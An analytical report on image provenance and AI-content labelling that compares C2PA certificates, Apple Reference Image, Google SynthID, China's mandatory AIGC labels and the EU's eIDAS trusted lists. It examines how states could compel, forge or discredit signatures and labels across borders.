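Horshack found the flaw in a week and published it. An intelligence agency could buy the same camera, look for the same kind of flaw and keep it secret. More expensive protection does not remove this danger. In August 2026, a researcher showed that an attacker can make even Android phones with the highest assurance level sign false images.

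For an agency in A, misusing a device has several advantages over compelling a CA. The agency doesn't have to serve an order, and no CA employees learn of the operation. It can choose a camera from a neutral country, or from B itself. A forgery made by compelling a CA carries that CA's name, but the camera's certificate is genuine and leads back to an honest manufacturer and CA, so an investigator who follows the chain finds nothing that points to A.

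This weakens B's remedy against the forged picture of the burned village, which was to remove the compelled CA from its trust list. If A misused a Japanese camera, B would have to distrust a CA that had done nothing wrong, or persuade the manufacturer to revoke. A false picture of an atrocity can do its damage in a day, but Nikon took about two weeks from the first public report to its revocation notice, even with a published demonstration to work from. B might have only a suspicious picture and a denial from A.

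Once the manufacturer revokes a certificate, people in B are protected only if their validators act on the revocation. A Japanese company revoked the Nikon certificates, and more than six months later an American company's validator was still accepting one. A viewer in a third country had no say in either decision. B could build a validator that always checks for revocation, but its queries would tell foreign CAs what B's residents were looking at. B could relay residents' queries to hide who was asking, but then its own government could see what each resident checked, and dissidents might reasonably prefer to have the foreign CA see their queries instead.

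Strict checking also gives more power to whoever controls the CA. Suppose a journalist in A photographs soldiers firing on a crowd, using a camera that a CA in A certified. A's government could order the CA to revoke the camera's certificate, and validators in B that always query the CA would then reject the pictures. On the literal reading of version 2.3, they would reject even those taken long before the order. The government could also forbid the CA from revoking a certificate that its own agency was misusing, and the same validators would keep accepting the agency's forgeries.

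## Apple Reference Image and Google SynthID: one company does the checking

Nikon's camera put a genuine signature on an image that its sensor had never captured. Apple Reference Image, announced in September 2026, addresses that kind of failure by having the sensor sign the pixels before any other part of the phone can change them. It is an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple certifies the sensors, supplies the timestamps, signs the finished pictures and runs the revocation service, without using C2PA's trust list. Google's SynthID watermark identifies AI-generated content instead of authenticating photographs, but it also leaves the public dependent on one company's checks.

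### From sensor to signature

Apple (2026) published a technical description on 15 September. Sam Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds further details, some of them from a briefing Apple gave him before the launch. Gregory has worked on trustworthy camera apps with the human rights group WITNESS for about fifteen years. Together the two accounts describe these steps:

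1. On the factory line, each image sensor generates its own signing key when it first starts up. The secret key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies only the public key. A factory record links the sensor to the phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave.
2. When the photographer chooses Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state in which its firmware cannot modify the data. It signs the raw pixels immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives them.
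3. The Secure Enclave signs the few facts that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom.
4. The phone adds two timestamps from Apple's own service, one from before the capture and one from after it. The result is a "digital negative", which stays on the phone.
5. If the photographer decides to "develop" the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for processing personal data that Apple itself cannot see. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together, and turn the raw data into a viewable picture.
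6. Apple's signing service signs that picture. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature.

Two timestamps set the earliest and latest times at which a photo could have been taken. The phone regularly asks Apple for a signed statement of the time, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest one. If Apple issued that statement at time *t*₁, and the sensor signs it together with the pixels, the photo must have been taken after *t*₁. The second statement, issued at *t*₂, shows that the photo existed by then. An ordinary C2PA timestamp gives only the later limit. Reference mode also works offline, but the interval is wider. A reporter who loses her connection at noon and regains it at eight in the evening can prove only that she took the picture during those eight hours.

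Apple needs the cloud step because software has to turn raw sensor data into a picture, and a compromised phone could alter the image during that process. The software works out the full colour of each pixel, adjusts the tones and compresses the file. Apple therefore does this work on its servers and lets outside experts examine the software, according to Apple's description, quoted by the software developer Michael Tsai in *Apple Reference Image* (2026).

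The photographer also keeps an ordinary photo, which she can edit as she likes. A viewer can compare it with the reference image, which will still show anyone she has erased. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and purges it after 30 days unless she restores it. Once the negative is purged, nobody can check the sensor's signature again, and the remaining evidence is Apple's statement that it checked the signature.

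### Revocation and anonymity

Apple can revoke one picture or all the pictures from one sensor. This improves on the Nikon case, in which every honest photographer lost the proof for every picture. To do this, Apple keeps a private record that matches each picture's identifier to the sensor that took it. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's assurance that the revocation service never has access to the image data. Devices make the final check against lists they store locally, so nobody learns which photo a person is looking at. C2PA forbids this method for its own certificates.

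Apple uses a secret AI model to help decide what to revoke. Gregory explains that the model scores how well a picture's raw data matches the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor. If a series of pictures deviates too far from those characteristics, Apple can revoke everything from that sensor. Gregory thinks the secrecy is defensible because publishing the model would show attackers how to beat it. The secrecy also prevents photographers whose pictures are revoked this way from examining the reasoning.

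One of Apple's three core requirements is that an outside observer cannot tell whether two reference images came from the same device. Schneier writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but a reader correctly objected in the comments that Apple promises the opposite.

Apple, however, has a private record that links pictures to sensors, and the factory record links sensors to phones. If the company can combine the two, it can probably find out which phone took a published picture, and a government with legal power over Apple could demand that information. The photographer is anonymous to the public and to a foreign army, but perhaps not to that government.

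The photographer could also reveal her identity by sharing a Reference mode photo before it is developed. Another of Schneier's readers quoted an Apple support page warning that such a photo may contain the phone's serial number and parts of the scene outside the zoomed frame.

### Apple's case against C2PA, and the case against Apple

Apple has two main complaints about systems built on C2PA. These systems attach provenance data after capture and certify each later edit, so an attacker who compromises any point in the chain can falsify the result without the viewer noticing. They can also tie a picture to a particular device or person, which puts photographers in dangerous places at risk.

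The first complaint is strong on capture, because a signature made on the sensor stops an attacker from inserting false data between the lens and the processor. It is weaker on editing, because Apple avoids the problem by not certifying edits. A newspaper that crops a picture gets a signed original for comparison, but no signed record of the changes. The privacy complaint is partly fair, because an observer can link pictures from a camera that reuses one certificate, even though C2PA's core certificates name a product rather than a person.

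Apple doesn't seem to need a separate system for any of this. One reader of Schneier's blog argued that Apple could have done it all within C2PA, and that an open standard would have let other companies' products work with it.

Gregory calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet seen for ensuring that a photo shows reality. He also credits Apple for separating trust in the picture from the photographer's identity, for planning what to do when the protection fails, and for not collecting location data, which can be inaccurate and expose people. His praise carries some weight because he helped draft C2PA's guiding principles and its study of possible harms. But he was judging a design that Apple had published only two days earlier.

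InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) summarises software developers' objections on Hacker News and Reddit. The simplest is that someone can photograph a screen. A propaganda office could display an AI-generated image of a massacre on a good monitor and photograph it in Reference mode, and the sensor would correctly sign the light that reached it. Makers of specialist capture apps have tested for this trick for some time, but Gregory notes that Apple does not specify whether its fraud model does. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) points out that the system also cannot reveal that people staged a scene.

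The developers also objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. In July 2026, before the launch, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that a researcher had won a $150,000 award for finding a path traversal in Private Cloud Compute, a type of bug that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The servers behind both guarantees had at least one serious flaw, and an outsider could find it, though this does not show that anyone could have forged or read a reference image.

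### A single signer abroad

Apple is an American company that sells phones in most of the world, so many governments have some leverage over it. It is legally unclear whether any of them could force Apple to sign, refuse or revoke a reference image, and there is no known case. The design does show what each order would involve.

An order to sign could require Apple to certify an intelligence agency's key at the factory stage, as if the key belonged to a sensor. The cloud would then develop the agency's fabricated negative exactly as it develops a genuine one, and experts who examined the cloud software would find nothing wrong with it. The fraud model might flag the negative, but Apple runs that model too.

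An order to refuse would be easier to carry out than under C2PA, because every reference image has to pass through Apple's servers, while a C2PA camera that already has its certificate can sign without further approval. Apple can withhold the feature by country, as it did at launch.

One of Schneier's readers feared that a government could have a journalist's phone declared compromised and so invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple can revoke by sensor or by picture, which makes honest revocation less harmful. It also makes political revocation easier, because an order to revoke one journalist's pictures would not affect anyone else's photographs, and few people would notice.

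A state that suspected such orders would have to reject all reference images or none, because they all carry the same signature. With a false C2PA manifest, it can drop one certificate authority and keep the rest. To reject reference images, the state would also need its own viewing software. The viewing tools that Apple (2026) announced are for Apple's operating systems, where other companies' apps can use its interfaces to display the images.

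The phones went on sale in mainland China, but the feature was not available there at launch "because of regulatory requirements", which Apple's announcement does not specify. In the European Union, users could develop and view reference images at launch but could not capture them with an iPhone 18 Pro.

China has since allowed some of Apple's other AI features. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that Apple needed Chinese approval and worked with Alibaba and Baidu. Testing began on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). Both reports are about Apple Intelligence, and it is unclear whether Reference Image will also become available there. If it does not, people in China will own phones with signing sensors but be unable to get a signature from Apple.

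### SynthID and who may run the detector

SynthID marks AI-generated content rather than certifying camera images. For images, *Authenticated Contradictions*, the March 2026 paper mentioned earlier, classes it as a "post-hoc" method, meaning that a neural network adds the mark after the AI model has finished the picture. A second network, the decoder, later checks for the mark. Designers typically train the two networks together, so that the first learns to make changes too faint for people to see and the second learns to detect them even after compression or cropping. For text, SynthID uses a secret key to influence the model's choice of words, much as the green-word method does.

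People can upload a picture to Google's Gemini app and ask whether it contains the SynthID mark, but they have to trust the answer.

By August 2026, companies including OpenAI had adopted Google's SynthID watermark for generated images, according to 9to5Mac. Apple, which built its own signing system to avoid relying on others, promised in September to add SynthID in a software update later that year and apply it to most edited images, depending on the edits. Apple did not say in its announcement who would hold the detection keys for its pictures.

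Wider adoption strengthens the case for an open detector, but publishing one is dangerous. An attacker with a copy of the decoder network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, then use those calculations to remove the mark from an AI picture or add it to a real one. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites studies in which researchers removed and transplanted the marks of open-source watermarking tools.

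Between hostile states, the forged mark may be the more useful of the two. If state A's soldiers burned a village and someone in state B photographed it, A could add an AI watermark to the photo and spread the marked copy. Even an honestly run detector would then label the genuine photo as machine-made.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

A publicly checkable watermark amounts to a digital signature hidden in an image's pixels, and a signature is hard to fit there. *Authenticated Contradictions* used Pixel Seal in its experiments, a watermark from Meta that stores 256 bits in an image. The ordinary signatures in the paper's manifests are 512 bits long, so they would not fit, and signatures that resist quantum computers are far longer.

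Errors make the problem worse. After a 10% crop, the worst-affected picture in the study returned 90.2% of its watermark bits correctly, so about 25 of the 256 were wrong. A watermark detector can tolerate that because it only checks whether enough bits match a known pattern, but a signature fails if a single bit is wrong. Error-correcting codes can correct these errors, but they need extra bits that the image has no room for.

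The signature has to be tied to a particular picture, or a forger could copy it onto another. An exact hash doesn't work for this, because compressing the picture even once changes the hash. The alternative is a looser fingerprint that stays the same when the picture changes only slightly. But if everyone can compute the fingerprint, an attacker can search for a different picture with the same one. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* notes that the C2PA specification acknowledges this weakness in the loose fingerprints it allows. Making the fingerprint loose enough to survive a social media upload makes the attacker's search easier, while a stricter fingerprint stops matching after ordinary use.

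*PVMark* avoids these difficulties by publishing a proof that the detector ran correctly. Such a proof would stop Google from lying about a result, but Google could still decline to run the test, or a government could tell it to decline.

Public checking also does not stop people from removing a watermark. The winning entry in a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, removed many kinds of watermark by having a generative model redraw the picture, with little loss of quality. Even a perfect public watermark could therefore prove only that a marked picture came from the issuer, and a missing watermark would not prove that a picture came from somewhere else.

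### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A file can carry both a manifest and a watermark, and no rule requires them to agree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, by four researchers at Case Western Reserve University and the University of California, Los Angeles, tests what happens when they conflict.

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open AI model, and marked them with Pixel Seal. They then signed copies of each marked image with two different manifests. The honest manifest stated that an AI model had created the image. The misleading one stated that a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" had edited it, and left out the field for the image's origin. This did not require breaking any cryptography, and on the researchers' reading it broke no C2PA rule, because the field is optional. They also made compressed,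 cropped and simulated-screenshot versions of the marked images and signed those with the misleading manifest. With the unmarked originals and marked images without a manifest, this made 3,500 test files.

| Test files | Number | Watermark bits read correctly | Verdict of the joint check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark, no manifest | 500 | 50.2% on average, about what chance gives | No signal |
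| Watermark only | 500 | 99.9% on average | AI-made, no manifest |
| Watermark and honest manifest | 500 | 99.9% on average | Consistent |
| Watermark and misleading manifest | 500 | 99.9% on average | Contradiction |
| The same after compression, cropping or a screenshot | 1,500 | At least 90.2% in every file | Contradiction |

The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site labeled the same picture AI-generated or human-edited, depending on which manifest the researchers attached. It did not look for the watermark. The researchers' own check compares the manifest with the watermark, and it classified all 3,500 files correctly.

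That perfect score is less impressive because the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, every picture was AI-made, and nobody tried to remove or forge a mark. In effect, they showed that Pixel Seal survives ordinary handling and that comparing two reliable answers is easy. They also signed with a certificate they had issued themselves, so their fakes would be rated Valid but not Trusted under C2PA, and the Verify site displayed a warning that it did not recognise the issuer. A forger who used a certified editing program would avoid that warning. The simpler finding, that a public verification tool did not check half the evidence, matters more.

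In this constructed case, a viewer should believe the watermark because it is positive evidence that an AI system produced the pixels. The manifest omits AI involvement but contains no claim that contradicts the watermark.

The meaning of an AI watermark depends on the picture. Once Apple adds SynthID to edited photos, a real photograph may carry the watermark because someone erased a cyclist from it. If the manifest mentions only an edit, the joint check of manifest and watermark would label the photo a contradiction, even though the scene was real. A signed reference image would settle that case because it would still show the cyclist. If the reference image itself contained an AI watermark, the most likely explanation might be that someone had photographed a screen, if the watermark can survive being photographed.

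All this assumes that the viewer trusts whoever runs the detector. If Google reports an AI mark on a photograph that embarrasses the US government, a viewer in a country that distrusts the United States cannot tell whether the detection is correct, the mark was forged, or Google was ordered to make a false report. His own government will have a strong incentive to tell him that the mark was forged or the report was false.

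## China's mandatory AI labels

Google decides how SynthID works and who may run its detector, while in China the government makes such decisions for every AI company that serves the public. Since 1 September 2025, AI companies there have had to label what their systems generate, and app stores, social platforms and users have also had duties. The hidden label is a line of plain text in the file, which companies may sign but don't have to. The state controls the system through its power over the companies that write and read the labels.

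The labeling duties come from the Labelling Measures, 14 articles that China's internet regulator and three other agencies issued in March 2025 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知*, 2025). The label format comes from the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (GB 45438-2025). Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that the "GB" prefix marks a standard as mandatory, while "GB/T" standards are only recommended.

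### Visible labels and the duties of each party

An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. On a picture, the label must combine "AI", or the Chinese for it, with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must appear at an edge or corner, in characters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side is long. A video must show the same notice at the start for at least two seconds. An audio clip can have either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

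AI companies must add explicit labels where the public might otherwise be confused, for example by cloned voices, swapped faces or pictures made from a text prompt. If a user asks for a copy without the explicit label, the company may provide one as long as its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and it keeps a record of the recipient for at least six months. The file must still contain the implicit label, which is machine-readable.

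App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

Platforms have to check the metadata of uploaded files and show one of three notices. If the metadata clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no metadata label but the user has declared AI use, the platform says the content "may be" AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the content as "suspected" to be AI-generated.

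Commentators disagree about whether platforms must search for such traces. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes active detection as mandatory. Yu Yonghe, head of the regulator's technology bureau, wrote in February 2026 that it is not (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, 2026). The text of the Measures supports Yu. It orders platforms to check metadata, but the "suspected" notice applies only once a platform has detected traces. The regulator's campaigns still push platforms to search for them.

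### The record inside the file

The standard prescribes seven fields. This is what the record might look like in a picture from an invented company, ExampleAI, just after its service has made it:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"ExampleAI",
"ProduceID":"IMG-000417",
"ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"ExampleAI",
"PropagateID":"IMG-000417",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

| Field | Content | Who is responsible for it |
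|---|---|---|
| Label | "1" for AI-generated, "2" for possibly, "3" for suspected | The AI company, or a platform that finds no label |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI company | The AI company |
| ProduceID | The company's unique number for this item | The AI company |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional data to protect the content and label from tampering | The AI company |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform | The platform |
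| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this item | The platform |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional protective data | The platform |

At first the platform fields repeat the AI company's details. When someone posts the picture, the platform replaces these with its own name and number. A file may hold only one such record, and the regulator requires it to show only the latest platform. An investigator can therefore see which AI company generated the picture and where it was last posted, but not the platforms in between. The record has no field for the time, the device or later edits, all of which a C2PA manifest can include.

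The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published guides on where to put the record. For pictures, it goes into XMP, a metadata format that many programs can read, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). The picture guide includes sample Python code for inserting the record.

Writing a label requires no special access. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* gives customers a template with placeholder values for the producer and the content number, which they replace with the real ones. This makes it easier for companies to comply, but it also shows how easily a customer could enter false values.

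### Whether anyone has to sign it

The standard clearly allows the label to be plain metadata, and nothing in the compulsory contents would let a platform verify who wrote the record. Summaries of the system can give another impression. OCPL, for instance, describes implicit labels as creating "a verifiable chain of provenance".

The reserved fields are the only place for a signature. The standard uses 应 ("shall") for most requirements, but 可, which Geopolitechs translates as "can", for the protective data in these fields. The contents must be a text string, but the company decides whether to include any protection. The standard's example of a signed label isn't binding either, because it appears in an annex marked as informative.

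The Standardization Administration of China describes the value in that example as a digital signature made with a hash algorithm, but the printed value has only 40 hexadecimal digits, or 160 bits. That is the length of a hash from the old SHA-1 function and less than a third the length of an ordinary 512-bit signature. If the value is just a hash, it does not protect the record from tampering, because anyone who changes the record can calculate a new hash.

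TC260 gave better instructions in August 2025, in one of six practice guides listed in MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025), a company can sign the label and tie it to the picture with a hash or a looser content fingerprint, so that nobody can move the label to another file unnoticed. The guide identifies algorithms by standard code numbers, so it can accommodate China's own signature algorithm, SM2. Practice guides are not binding, as OCPL notes of the companion guide on detection, so the mandatory parts of the format, including its type and version number, apply only to companies that choose to use it.

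A company that does sign would have to sign only its own part, because a signature that included the platform fields would fail as soon as a platform filled them in. The company would have to leave the platform to protect the rest with the second reserved field.

The standard doesn't name a certificate authority (CA), trust list or revocation service, and Digital Policy Alert's summary of the security guide doesn't mention any of these. An AI company could make its own key pair and publish the public key, or buy a certificate from a commercial CA, most likely a Chinese one. Either way, a platform would need to know which keys to accept, and neither the Measures nor the standard specifies which.

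The Measures require platforms to look for a label, but they do not require anyone to check the signature or establish that the label is genuine. The security guide also allows protective data that only the company, or someone with whom it shares a secret, can verify. A doubtful label would then go back to the company that supposedly wrote it for checking.

### Control without a root certificate

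That may be enough for the Chinese authorities, because they know who the companies are and can hold them accountable. According to OCPL, an AI company must complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration before it launches a public service. The Measures require it to include its labelling documents in its filing and security assessment, and to share labelling information to help fight crime.

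Provider codes connect the file to this registration system. TC260 adopted rules for them on 14 March 2025 to support the Measures and the standard (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*, 2025). Suppose the police find a fake video of a bank run. The producer field identifies a company, which can look up the content number and give the police a suspect if it kept a record of the account that requested the video. If the company has no such number on file, the police have reason to think that the label is false. The logs of users who received copies without visible labels serve the same purpose.

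All of this works without a signature, but only for someone who can compel an answer. A newspaper in Tokyo that finds the same video can read the company's name but cannot find out whether the company put it there.

Signing is therefore the least important of the four powers over provenance in China. The regulator's filing system serves much of the same purpose as certificates and trust lists in C2PA, because a company that cannot lawfully launch its service cannot lawfully issue labels. The law also governs how labels are displayed, which C2PA leaves largely to platforms. Foreign companies have no control over the labels, which are plain text and have no root certificate that could be removed from a trust list, as browser makers did with Chinese certificate authorities including CNNIC and WoSign.

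To pass off a fake as a genuine photograph under C2PA, a state agency needs a key with a trusted certificate. The Chinese label can only mark content as artificial, so its main political danger is that a dishonest state could use it to discredit genuine content. Anyone with a metadata editor could insert a plain-text record with the value "1" into a real photograph of police beating a demonstrator, and a platform that followed the Measures would tell viewers that the picture was AI-generated. The platform could also label the picture as "suspected" AI-generated content based on its own detector, even without a record.

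The Measures prohibit forging labels and using improper labelling to harm others. But the photographer would have to complain to the agencies that run the system, one of which is the police ministry. The fact that the design permits this abuse does not show that officials have committed it. Requiring the AI company's signature would make such forgery harder for private individuals, but it would hinder the state less, because the state could order a company to sign.

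### Why the regulator chose cheap metadata

Yu gives cost as the main reason. He accepts that watermarking is more robust, but says many small and medium-sized websites lack the technical skill for it. The regulator therefore combined visible labels with metadata, and reserved the security fields for companies able to do more. Recording every platform that had carried a file would have made tracing easier but raised the costs of transmission, storage and processing, so the label records only the most recent platform. Yu also attributes the choice on detection to the limits of what platforms can recognise.

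The Cyberspace Administration of China had already argued, when it published the Measures, that watermarking multimedia files and hiding marks in the wording of text were either technically difficult or likely to raise companies' costs. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

These reasons are credible. A rule that covers a whole country's websites has to be simple enough for the least capable of them to follow, and thousands of companies could add plain metadata within the six months they were given. But the label is easily lost. Yu lists watermarking and the mutual recognition of implicit labels between platforms as future work, so the regulator seems to regard the present format as a start.

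### The first ten months

According to Yu's preliminary figures, the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items after four months and had given users more than a billion files containing labels. The difference between these totals suggests that most of the 150 billion items were content such as on-screen chatbot answers, which have no file to carry metadata. Platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items. In a survey by the standards committee's secretariat one month after mandatory labelling began, 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels and 60% found them effective as a warning.

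These figures count labels, so they leave out the unlabelled content that got through. OCPL's review of nearly ten months of enforcement found plenty of it. In February 2026, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on the social platform Rednote. In early June, after a new enforcement campaign had begun, Qian still found clearly AI-made videos without labels on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels.

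One campaign by the Cyberspace Administration cleared 960,000 items in two months. That is equivalent to less than 1% of the more than 130 million videos people in China upload each day. The comparison gives a sense of scale but not a failure rate, because most uploads break no rule and the 960,000 items included problematic content other than unlabelled AI material.

Rednote's own figures need similar care. The company says it handled over a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts made with AI. Rednote has a commercial motive to act, since automated accounts undermine a service that sells human connection. OCPL suggests that platforms that earn money from traffic alone may be more tolerant of such accounts.

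The metadata is the weak point because it is as easy to strip from a file as a C2PA manifest. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao also offer tools that erase the visible label. Once the labels are gone, platforms have to rely on detectors and human reviewers. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors identified 91% of wholly AI-made images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered.

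Detectors also flag human work as AI-generated. Users of Rednote and Weibo complain that platforms flagged posts they had written themselves, often following popular templates. Digital artists have had so much work marked as possibly AI-made that some livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs. No binding standard sets an acceptable rate for false flags or for missed AI content. A mistaken flag could harm a photographer with evidence of official wrongdoing as much as a malicious one, and viewers couldn't tell which it was.

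Commercial incentives also weaken the visible label. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina watermarks free users' output but not paying customers'. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 adds no watermark by default. It does not have to comply with the Chinese rules because the labelling duties rest on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which applies to services provided within China. People in China can reach Seedance through a VPN and post the results at home. The regulator has legal power over ByteDance and could presumably extend the rules, but it has no such power over most foreign AI companies.

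### A file that crosses the border

Suppose a user in Shanghai has ExampleAI make a picture of a burning oil refinery and obtains a copy without the visible label. The file still contains a statement that an AI system made it. He sends it to a reader in Berlin, who opens it in a C2PA validator to check whether AI made it. The validator does not read that statement. It looks for a manifest, finds none, and reports that the picture has no Content Credentials, the same result it gives for most genuine photographs.

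The reader could see the whole record by opening the file in an ordinary metadata viewer. She would probably be right to believe it, since few people have a reason to call their own picture fake. But if the picture embarrassed a government, someone might well have added the record to discredit the picture. A signature in the reserved field would help only if she had ExampleAI's public key, software that could read the Chinese format, and some reason to trust the company.

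The result could be worse if the picture passed through a C2PA-certified editing program. The program might sign the edited file with a manifest that recorded a crop but left the origin blank. The validator could then grade the manifest as Trusted and show the reader nothing about AI, even though the Chinese record was still in the file. Researchers have produced this kind of contradiction between a manifest and a watermark.

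In the other direction, an American service generates the refinery picture and signs a manifest that declares it AI-made. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) includes advice on this use of Content Credentials. A user then uploads the file to a Chinese platform without mentioning AI. The platform checks for the "AIGC" record and finds none.

The platform's next step is arguable. The Measures define an implicit label as a technical mark in the file's data that users don't readily notice, which is broad enough to include a C2PA manifest. However, the mandatory standard recognises metadata labels only in its own format. A cautious platform could treat the manifest as one of the "other traces" of AI and show the "suspected" notice. Its viewers would then be told only that the picture is suspected to be AI-generated, although the American company had signed a statement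 that it was. A platform that doesn't read manifests, and whose detector misses the picture, would show no notice.

Reading both formats is feasible. Feng reported in *TikTok automatically tags external AI-generated content* that when TikTok began labelling content using other services' metadata, its Chinese sister app Douyin was working on similar technology with its own published standard. But companies have limited reason to read both. Even outside China, platforms miss each other's marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

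An AI company that sells in both markets could write the Chinese record first and then sign the whole file under C2PA. Both sides could read that file until somebody posted it in China, where the law would require the platform to add its own name and number to the metadata. That change would break the C2PA signature unless the signature didn't cover that part of the file, and a validator in Berlin would report tampering. The platform could avoid this by signing a new manifest that recorded the change, but it would need a certificate from a CA on C2PA's list to get a Trusted result.

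The Chinese rules have no notice that marks a real photograph from a C2PA camera as genuine. The platform doesn't have to take the camera's signature into account, and its detector may still flag the picture. A viewer in Berlin could then see the photograph marked as Trusted while a viewer in Shanghai sees it marked as suspected AI.

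## The European Union's trusted lists and marking rules

In China, one regulator can give orders to both the company that writes a label and the platform that reads it. In the European Union (EU), the 27 member states accept one another's electronic signatures, but each state supervises the certificate authorities (CAs) in its own territory. This arrangement dates from 2014, before AI-generated pictures were a public concern, and the EU's marking rules for AI output do not use it. Still, it is a working system in which governments, not software companies, decide whose signatures count across borders.

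### Twenty-seven lists and a list of lists

The EU's eIDAS regulation governs electronic identification and "trust services", such as issuing certificates and timestamps. A company that provides these services can apply to become "qualified". It must pass an audit before a national authority grants the status and records it on that country's trusted list, according to the European Commission's guidance on electronic signatures. Each member state manages and publishes its own list. The lists follow a common template, which the Commission amended in October 2025, according to Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission.

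The Commission also publishes a central list with the address of every national list and the certificates for checking that each one is genuine. To check an Estonian signature, software loads the Commission's list, follows the address to Estonia's list, verifies that list, and looks up the Estonian CA there. The Commission vouches for the national lists, and member states vouch for the companies on them. The EU has no root certificate of its own above the national CAs.

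Only Estonia's supervisor can admit an Estonian company to the trusted list or withdraw its status. If officials in another member state think the supervisor is careless, they can complain but can't remove the company. This suits governments that trust each other's officials most of the time. It also means a company listed by the weakest supervisor is qualified in all 27 countries.

### The legal effect of a qualified seal

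An electronic seal is an organisation's counterpart to a personal signature and uses the same mathematics. A seal is qualified if the organisation has a qualified certificate from a listed provider and creates the seal with a device that the EU's rules recognise as secure. Servers often create the seals. DOME, a European online marketplace for cloud services, describes a typical setup in which a server with a protected key module seals invoices automatically, while an employee who signs a contract for the company uses a personal certificate. A picture agency or AI company could use a server to seal its files in the same way.

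Under Article 35 of eIDAS, courts presume that data with a qualified seal is intact and comes from the organisation named in the certificate. Every member state must recognise a qualified seal based on a certificate issued in any other. If a newspaper in Hamburg puts a qualified seal on a photograph that later becomes evidence in Lyon, the French court presumes that the newspaper sealed this exact file, and anyone who disputes that has to produce evidence. A qualified timestamp creates a similar presumption about the time it shows.

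C2PA's Trusted grade does not carry this legal presumption, which covers only a file's origin and integrity. If the Hamburg newspaper had sealed one of the false Nikon pictures in good faith, the seal would be valid even though the picture was false.

### The dispute over Article 45

The 2014 regulation also created the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), which names the organisation behind a website. It never became popular, and an open letter published by the EFF (2022), an American digital rights group, blamed flaws in its technical design. In June 2021 the Commission proposed revising Article 45 so that browsers would have to accept these certificates. Until then browser makers had decided for themselves which CAs to trust and could remove any they considered unsafe.

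The critics mainly feared interception by the method that Soghoian and Stamm described. Last Chance for eIDAS's *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?* explains that each member state could designate CAs whose certificates browsers had to recognise. A government could then order one of its own CAs to certify false websites, and browser makers might not be allowed to remove it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, objected that the draft would force browsers to suspend the policies they use to vet CAs.

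The dispute peaked in November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the text. The Record reported that more than 300 security experts had signed a letter asking the EU to make clear that Article 45 would not interfere with decisions about which keys and certificates secure web traffic. The letter later had more than 400 signatories from 33 countries, according to iTnews Asia's *EU row over certificate authority mandates continues*. OpenSSF (2023), an open-source security group, signed a separate industry letter and warned that browsers might have to accept CAs they had already refused or had removed after repeated failures.

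epicenter.works' *eIDAS Article 45 Recommendations* looked beyond Europe. Once browsers had a mechanism for accepting CAs chosen by governments, less scrupulous governments could demand to use it too. Kazakhstan had already tried to intercept its residents' traffic with a state root certificate, so this was a realistic concern.

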